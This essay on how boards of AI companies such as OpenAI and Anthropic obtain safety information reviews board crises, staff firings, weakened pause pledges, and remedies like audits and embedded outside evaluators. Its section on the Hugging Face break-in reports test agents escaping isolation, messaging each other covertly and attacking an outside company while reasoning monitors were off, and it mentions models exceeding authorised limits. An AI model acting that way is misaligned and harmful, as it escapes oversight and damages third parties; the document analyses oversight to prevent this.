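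In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board that replaced hers, answered that an outside review had found no safety concern behind the dismissal.

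Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two of the safety episodes. In one, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor.

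Directors can check whether people followed a procedure much more easily than they can check a test result, so the claim that they cannot check safety evidence is too broad. Toner could find out whether a panel had approved something without understanding GPT-4. But she had to know there was something to ask about, and without the employee in the corridor, nobody on the board would have asked about India.

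Sutskever later explained part of how the outside directors reached their decision. In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent them a 52-page document accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), written by a ChatGPT user's lawyers, quotes Murati as accusing Altman of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things.

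Sutskever helped lead a team that studied how to control future AI systems, so one could call this influence by a specialist. But he was also a director and a senior manager, and his document was about Altman's honesty rather than the results of safety tests.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and D'Angelo was the only one of the three outside directors to keep his seat.

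Pressure from the workforce best explains this reversal. The directors could hardly refuse the employees' demands when the alternative was a company with almost no staff. The employees' motives are harder to establish. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many also thought that the board had acted recklessly and explained itself badly. Safety staff were a small part of the workforce, so we cannot infer what they in particular wanted from a letter that nine in ten employees signed.

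The outside directors did get Altman to return without a board seat and to accept an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The reviewers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

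The lawyers in the ChatGPT user's case allege instead that the board fired Altman over safety. The two explanations overlap. If a director can't believe what the chief executive tells her about safety procedures, she has lost trust in him and also has a safety problem, even if no particular product worries her.

### The safety committee delays two models

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee took its present form after the crisis. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee's questions and requests for data had also delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted.

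This is the best evidence so far of real board control at an AI company, and it contradicts the idea that boards simply approve what reaches them. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, so he can check more of the evidence than most directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he would also serve on the committee, which gave it a second expert.

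Still, Kolter was describing his own committee, and Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders know little about when or why it stepped in. The staff may have been the first to want the delays. If a safety tester told Kolter that a model needed three more weeks of testing, and he then requested them, the committee would have used its power to carry out the staff's idea. That would be sound deference if an informed committee would have wanted the three weeks anyway. A delay also harms the company less than a cancellation, so we can't infer from the lack of resistance how executives would treat a committee that wanted to cancel a model.

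### The dispute over the preparedness team

Safety staff at OpenAI have often lacked control over their own resources and organisation. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Altman agreed that the company had more to do. OpenAI then moved the team's members into its other research groups.

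PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing *Wired*, describes a larger reorganisation in July 2026, when OpenAI brought its safety and research teams together shortly before Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, under Glaese. Chen said OpenAI made the change because it was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

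In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had gone further and disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The next day a company spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. According to Constantin, no one disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

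The arrangement could change what directors hear, whether or not those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. One group might know that a model can break into computers, and another that it hides its mistakes. Each could report a tolerable risk even though the combination is dangerous. Diane Vaughan called this kind of loss of information at NASA "structural secrecy". Jain could prevent it if all the groups report fully to her.

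Chen expected closer integration to bring safety work into decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. He may be right, since a safety researcher who helps plan a model can get a dangerous feature removed before anyone spends money on it. But Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, and if she settles a conflict between the two herself, the board's committee may see only her decision.

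Chen's memo suggests that executives control how the safety staff are organised. This doesn't show that executives dominate the board, because an informed board might have wanted the same arrangement.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The test used about 1,200 agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Not For Private Gain gives the following sequence of events, based largely on what OpenAI and its researchers later disclosed.

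| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents exchange messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team notices but does not understand how serious this is. |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advise that OpenAI need not stop them. |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. |
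| About a week later | OpenAI realises that its models were responsible, after Hugging Face has made the attack public. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack. |

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the two employees, the company added no new protections. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read a model's written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

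If the *Times* is right, executives overruled specialists on a question where an informed board might well have sided with the specialists. That would come close to executive dominance. But the staff who advised on 27 June that the tests could continue presumably had technical knowledge too, and their judgement prevailed even though it was wrong. Specialists disagreed about the danger, as they did at NASA before the Challenger launch. A company that receives hundreds of warnings will also have ignored some that later prove right, so it would help to know how many similar emails the executives received and what they did about them.

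The break-in also weakens the claim that safety staff produce the evidence. No monitors were running on the tests, so the safety staff had no alerts to pass on, and OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. Even directors with enough expertise to understand every safety report would not have learned of the attack from those reports.

It is much less clear what the directors knew. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in late July, after the attack, that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. By September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had taken part in any of the decisions that led to the attack. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help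 its part-time directors supervise the company.

The committee's minutes and papers from those months are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether executives withheld information about the escapes from the committee or the committee knew about them and raised no objection.

A court case may make some of those papers public. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He is suing both the nonprofit and the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson accused Bonta of singling out one company for a problem that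 every major AI lab had found. The spokesperson also pointed to the independent reports and stronger safeguards that had followed the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Astra, and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires development to stop at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards for that level. Its next model, Astra, was a test of this rule. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in August, restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks on 1 September.

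Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated the framework by then and was improvising safeguards as needed. OpenAI had promised to update the framework, and it did list its safeguards, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. But if a list in a company announcement satisfies the rule, executives can end a halt whenever they like by publishing one. The committee could have insisted on seeing the new standards first.

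Later in September OpenAI dropped the planned launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company cited safety concerns, and attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole.

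Several groups could have been behind that decision. The test results counted against releasing the model, and the safety staff may have recommended holding it back. Executives had reasons of their own not to release a model that might misbehave in public two months after the Hugging Face attack. The committee had the power to stop the launch and, according to Kolter, had delayed models before. Many employees were also calling for slower development.

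Staff dominance is the least likely explanation, even if the safety staff made the recommendation and everybody above them accepted it. Dominance requires an outcome that an informed board would have rejected, and directors who understood that the model had acted outside its limits would hardly have insisted on releasing it. Choosing between the other explanations requires knowing the order of events. If the committee asked for the delay before the chief executive had decided, the board had real control. If executives told the committee after they had decided, the committee may have had no influence, or the executives may have delayed the release because they expected the committee to object to it.

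### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes how security staff questioned several people, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Security staff suspected the three of giving secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*. OpenAI fired the three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal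 Chats*.

The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a safety nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the reason in his case was that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself.

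A week after the dismissals, the three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the story. They asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, to avoid building models that people cannot monitor, and to set clear rules on how employees may deal with outside safety groups.

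OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note that Financial Express reprinted. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the three about preserving the ability to monitor advanced models.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the different reasons given for the dismissals were probably pretexts. But one investigation can find different violations by different people, and a company worried about leaks has reason to dismiss them all at the same time. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the breach was.

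The episode tells us more about power than about motives, because a specialist and an executive disagreed. OpenAI told the *Journal* that Glaese had wanted to keep outside investigators from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR's team worked in its offices for six days. Glaese's concern seems to have carried more weight, although Korbak's side got an investigation and a published report. The company could later remove Korbak, and the researchers put their case to the committee only after they had left.

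By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member as well as a senior executive. He therefore had a kind of direct access to the board that most specialists lack, but he still lost his job.

An earlier dismissal may have taught employees to be careful about talking to directors. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak that he disputes. In a podcast interview that June, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had previously received a formal warning for sending some directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Korbak and his colleagues mention in their letter rumours that they had shared a "board-level memo", and say that nobody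 had asked them about it. None of this proves that OpenAI punishes people for talking to directors, but employees who believe it does will keep quiet.

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI's leaders say that critical debates happen every day. The committee could look into this without taking sides on the dismissals by counting the concerns it receives from safety staff each month and checking whether the number fell after 1 October.

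In November OpenAI partly met one of the researchers' requests by announcing agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to an accord it had signed at the White House, so the letter may have made no difference. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised in September.

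### What employees can force a company to do

Employees won the main demand of their 2023 letter within days. In 2026, employees used collective pressure to push for safety. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Over the summer, Wang and staff at several AI developers had also called for an international effort to slow AI down. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that went viral. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then endorsed the idea of pacing development.

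Wiblin thinks such pressure works partly because AI companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. The order of events fits his view, but the two chief executives were also responding to the Hugging Face attack and to public alarm. The demand for an international slowdown also differed from what employees wanted in 2023, when they had jobs waiting at another company and asked for something the directors could do that afternoon. No single board can deliver an international slowdown, and a chief executive can endorse one without changing much at his own company.

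The workforce is also an unreliable ally for safety staff. In 2023 almost all employees at one AI company sided with their chief executive against directors who said he had misled them, partly about safety procedures. When hundreds of employees now support what safety researchers want, the researchers gain influence beyond what their expertise and position give them. They could lose it if the next dispute threatens the value of employees' shares.

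Outside criticism can also change a company's plans. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. It would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington, and it would have stopped states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration wide discretion. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft. Wiblin urged employees to keep objecting, but the criticism he describes was public, so the change is weak evidence of pressure from employees.

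### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough. *Semafor* reported in February 2026 that a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

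Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose any change to the policy, and the board would approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. If Anthropic followed this procedure in 2026, executives wrote the proposal, the trustees had a chance to comment, and the directors voted to give up the promise.

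Executives could have won such a vote by warning that the existing promise might one day force the company to stop while its rivals carried on. The directors may then have approved a weaker policy than they wanted. But they may also have found the argument about careless rivals convincing, in which case they agreed with the executives rather than giving in.

Staff dominance is a poor explanation here, because under the procedure executives make the proposal. It is still possible, since a safety researcher who thinks Anthropic's models are safer than its rivals' could sincerely have wanted the company to keep competing and persuaded the executives. The workforce as a whole could have pushed either way, because employees hold shares in the company but many joined because they worry about AI.

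The new policy requires the board and the trust to approve any case that relies heavily on the dangers of other companies' models, which is where the old promise would have mattered most. A board in control might have demanded this rule. Early drafts would show whether the directors or trustees asked for it in return for their approval, or the executives had included it from the start.

The trust has also used its power to choose directors, appointing Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, nine months before the policy changed. Comparing executives' safety proposals before and after he joined would help show how much the trust's choice of directors affects executives' plans.

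## How a board can get knowledge of its own

OpenAI's directors learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India only through a chance meeting in a corridor. To depend less on luck, boards can employ investigators, appoint directors who understand the subject, ask for competing advice, or give staff a safe way to contact directors. These remedies address different problems. A director who knows machine learning can follow a technical paper that her colleagues cannot, but she is no better able than they are to notice that an executive has left a paper out.

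### An evaluation office that answers to the board

The IMF's Board has had its own investigators, the Independent Evaluation Office, since 2001. The office works separately from Management and staff and at arm's length from the Board, and its director chooses what to evaluate. Its terms of reference give it a right to information from Management and staff, except where legal privilege applies. The office therefore reduces the gap in knowledge between the Board and the staff, and it can take up questions that Management would never have put on the agenda.

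Much of what outsiders know about the Board's passivity comes from the office's evaluations of 2008 and 2018. But many Directors had the same complaints about Management in 2018 as in 2008, so learning about these problems did not enable the Board to fix them.

In *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024) reviewed the office's work from 2019 to 2023. They interviewed every Director's office and also surveyed staff, governments and outsiders, but only 10 to 15% of those surveyed replied. They thought the office was credible and had enough resources, and were more worried about what happens after it reports. Once the Board endorses a recommendation, Management draws up the plan for carrying it out. Earlier reviews had repeatedly found the follow-up too weak. García-Silva and colleagues wanted the office to have a formal say on whether each plan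 still matched what the Board had endorsed. Otherwise, Management can reinterpret a recommendation after accepting it.

The office is also slow. Its terms of reference forbid it to interfere with current operations, so it mostly studies decisions that the Board can no longer change. The reviewers asked it to finish full evaluations within 18 months and to do more evaluations early enough for the IMF to change course, as the office had done with the emergency response to Covid. Even if a full evaluation took 18 months, a Director who arrived the day it started and stayed for the median 21 months would have three months left when it ended.

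Staffing such an office is difficult too. An evaluator who hopes to return to an ordinary job in the organisation may not want to embarrass a future boss. The World Bank once barred its evaluators from going back, but people came to see the evaluation office as the end of a career, and the Bank dropped the rule.

An AI company's board could use an office like this to find out what executives did with the last fifty warnings from safety staff, which would show whether the emails about poor monitoring at OpenAI were unusual. The board could not use it to stop a release that was only days away.

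### Internal audit

Internal auditors can look at current work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. He bases this on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks for the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Most safety staff at an AI company would belong to the first or second line, so the auditors would check them as well as the executives.

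An auditor of this kind checks whether the company's procedures work and whether people follow them. She doesn't have to judge whether a model is dangerous. Helen Toner did an auditor's job when she checked Altman's claim about the safety panel's approvals. An auditor could also have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on its hacking tests. If 10% of a company's test runs have no monitor, an auditor who checks 30 runs at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% have no monitor, her chance is 45%, so she would need to check more runs or concentrate on the most dangerous tests.

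Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He found no research on internal audit at AI developers. Auditors may also look at the wrong things. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Boeing is listed there, yet its stockholders alleged that the directors heard almost nothing about the safety of its aircraft.

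Schuett concedes that audits have three limits. First, they take staff away from their work, and closer checking can also make staff put in less effort and speak less candidly to the board. Second, senior management can capture the auditors. A chief executive who sets the head auditor's pay and budget can prevent an investigation of model testing without forbidding it, by leaving the team too small to do it. Third, the quality of an audit depends on the auditors' skill. Someone who has spent twenty years checking payment systems may confirm that a safety test took place without noticing that it was too easy.

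### An independent risk officer

Auditors mostly check other people's decisions, while a chief risk officer takes part in them. Banks have had such officers for years. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was senior and well paid compared with the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

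Banks with a high score before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it, and were less exposed to very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of very large losses in the next. This timing makes it less likely that banks appointed strong risk officers because they were already safe. But a cautious chief executive might both pay a risk officer well and refuse risky loans, which would make the bank safer even if the risk officer did nothing. The study shows a correlation, so a board can't assume that creating the post would bring the same results.

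An AI company's board could change what the index measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final judgement on risk assessments with the chief executive. If the board alone could appoint, pay and dismiss the officer, executives would find it much harder to punish a refusal. They could still weaken the post by getting someone appointed who rarely disagrees or by giving the officer many other duties, so the board would want to see how often the officer had objected and what happened next.

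### Directors who know the subject

Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied financial experts among the independent directors of American banks in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014). Banks with more of these experts took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse once it came, although one might have expected such directors to restrain them.

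This is also a correlation, and banks that planned to take more risk may have recruited financial experts to help. Minton and colleagues thought the pattern was consistent with directors supporting risk-taking because it seemed good for shareholders at the time. If so, the directors' knowledge helped the board pursue its aims, which included taking risk. An AI company that appoints a brilliant engineer who wants faster releases may similarly make its board better informed but less cautious.

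An expert also has to persuade the other directors. Dennis Veltrop, Eric Molleman, Reggy Hooghiemstra and Hans van Ees asked more than 200 directors on 40 boards to rate one another, according to the University of Groningen's *Financial experts run the show on a board of directors*. Financial experts had higher status, and other directors were more likely to go along with them. Experts in the organisation's own field, such as a doctor on a hospital board, gained no extra status or influence. The researchers repeated the study twice with other data and found the same difference. In interviews, they heard of financial experts who left meetings when the discussion turned to the organisation's own field.

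The ratings measure influence among directors, and the financial experts may have deserved more influence on some questions. But the study suggests that one expert may not be enough for a board that wants technical knowledge. The chair may have to ask that person to speak, and Veltrop warned chairs not to assume that experts in the field will volunteer their doubts.

OpenAI's nonprofit made an unusually strong appointment of this kind in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated models for the US government. He remains a government adviser but will take no part in the government's model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI,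 so the government has lost some of his expertise.

Christiano seems unlikely to simply approve whatever executives propose. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also said that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

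The committee's other members are less likely to ignore two technical experts than one. But Christiano and Kolter are part-time directors who depend on OpenAI for the test results. Some of the IMF's Directors struggled to keep up even though they had their own offices. A few full-time researchers working only for the committee might add more to its knowledge than another eminent member would.

### Rival advice and real alternatives

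Even a board of experts has only one option to vote on if its staff write only one. *Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gives a reason for hearing from two partisan advisers instead of a single neutral one. In its model, the decision-maker cannot see how hard the advisers worked, so she can reward them only according to the decision.

Suppose the hospital board will buy the advanced radiotherapy machine if it sees only a good case for that machine, and the standard machine if it sees only a good case against the advanced one. If it sees both cases or neither, it postpones the decision. One physicist investigates, and she gets credit only if her work leads to a purchase. A search for either case succeeds 40% of the time. Once she has found the case for the advanced machine, finding the case against it would make the board postpone the purchase, so she stops looking.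 In 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of decisions, the board acts on one side's evidence when she could have found equally good evidence for the other side.

If two physicists each get credit for arguing a different side, both have a reason to search for evidence. Each also has a reason to hide the weak points in her own case, so the board relies on the other to expose them. This works only if both can see the same data. At an AI company, a team arguing against a release would need the original test results rather than a summary from the team arguing for it.

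The hospital can get some of the same benefit by hiring a physicist from elsewhere. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the standard machine, which is $3 million cheaper, would serve the patients just as well. If the outsider notices this three times in four and never recommends the standard machine wrongly, her advice saves $450,000 on average, before her fee of perhaps $20,000. But physicists at other hospitals may like advanced machines too, in which case her advice would be less useful than this calculation suggests.

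A cheaper measure is to require every important board paper to contain at least two options that the staff would be willing to carry out. For a new AI model, the second option might be to release it to a few hundred customers for a month while testing continues. This rule deals with agenda control directly, but there is little evidence that it works. The Israeli boards rarely got a choice of options, and the directors who did were reluctant to choose.

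Staff can also defeat the rule by writing a second option that nobody would choose. A board can make this harder by saying what the second option must achieve, such as halving the cost or allowing another four weeks of tests. It can also ask someone who doesn't support the proposal to write the second option.

### Protected channels from staff to the board

Executives may also stop a warning before it reaches the board, and formal reporting channels help prevent this. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised a further policy that would protect them from retaliation and send reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. The officer would also regularly update the board on serious breaches and overall trends.

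The board would therefore see most reports only in an executive's summary. Staff could use the channel to report that someone had broken the company's rules, but it was less suited to warning that the rules were too weak. When a company loosens its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, staff have fewer breaches to report, even if the danger has grown.

California law goes further in one respect. Since January 2026, the state has required large AI developers to give employees who assess or manage serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously, whether or not anyone has broken a company rule. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a safety tester had used such a channel to report OpenAI's poor monitoring, the directors should have learned of it, though perhaps up to three months later.

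Channels like these can still fail because nobody uses them, as NASA's did before Challenger's last flight. Anonymity protects people less when only three people know about a problem, and employees who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October may not want to rely on it. A month without reports therefore doesn't show a board that all is well. The board can learn more by having a director or an auditor talk to randomly selected safety staff every few months. If directors choose the names, executives can't send only their most contented employees, and colleagues have less reason to suspect that anyone who talks to a director is complaining.

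### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Outsiders had tested their models for years, but usually with limited access and little freedom to publish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or early versions of Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements with no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. METR (2026) disclosed that, as late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about a new model.

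Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published its own list of priorities and principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before the assessors published them. It is sensible to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it, but a board that hears about the flaw only after it is fixed may not realise how serious it was.

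The companies and the evaluators then argued about the terms. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

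Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four evaluators. The arrangements at the two companies compare as follows:

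| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run at first |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to escape human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
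| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

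Limits on conversation may matter more than limits on documents, because an outsider often needs an employee to tell her which document to ask for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo are taking part. NPR reports that if an employee outside the approved group approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore couldn't report a manager's mistake to them without the company knowing. Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. However, thezvi quotes a concession that lets Apollo say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

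Companies can also influence an evaluation by choosing who does it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI approves individual members of several of the teams. A company can have honest reasons for this, such as checking for security risks. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and other practical costs but pays it nothing beyond that, so Transluce has less to lose by being critical. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

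Evaluators with good access can still have more material than they can read. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack therefore relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and could not fully check their work. Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong.

Short investigations can still find things that a company has missed. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. It helped that they succeeded only if the system failed, an incentive like those Dewatripont and Tirole describe.

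Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a dispute about access or redactions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve it. Kolter and Christiano will therefore get an account of the company's safety tests that its executives haven't edited. It will include Transluce's findings about unreleased models, which they would need before a release and which the public version must leave out.

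The committee will still learn only about what Transluce was allowed to study. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused. The committee could ask for that list during the six weeks and tell the company to grant the requests the committee thinks are important.

thezvi notes that none of the four evaluators in the programme is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be the main job of Schuett's internal auditors. METR has wider scope at Anthropic, but its early reports provide little evidence about the new arrangement. It published one review of Anthropic's August Risk Report five days after the company announced the access, and another on 5 November. The first was probably based mostly on work METR did before it had that access.

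Evaluators and directors can also share blind spots. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and many people in the field have worked together or trained one another. They may all look hard for models that deceive their makers and pay less attention to, say, a badly designed product for teenagers. A board that wanted independent knowledge would choose at least one evaluator from another background.

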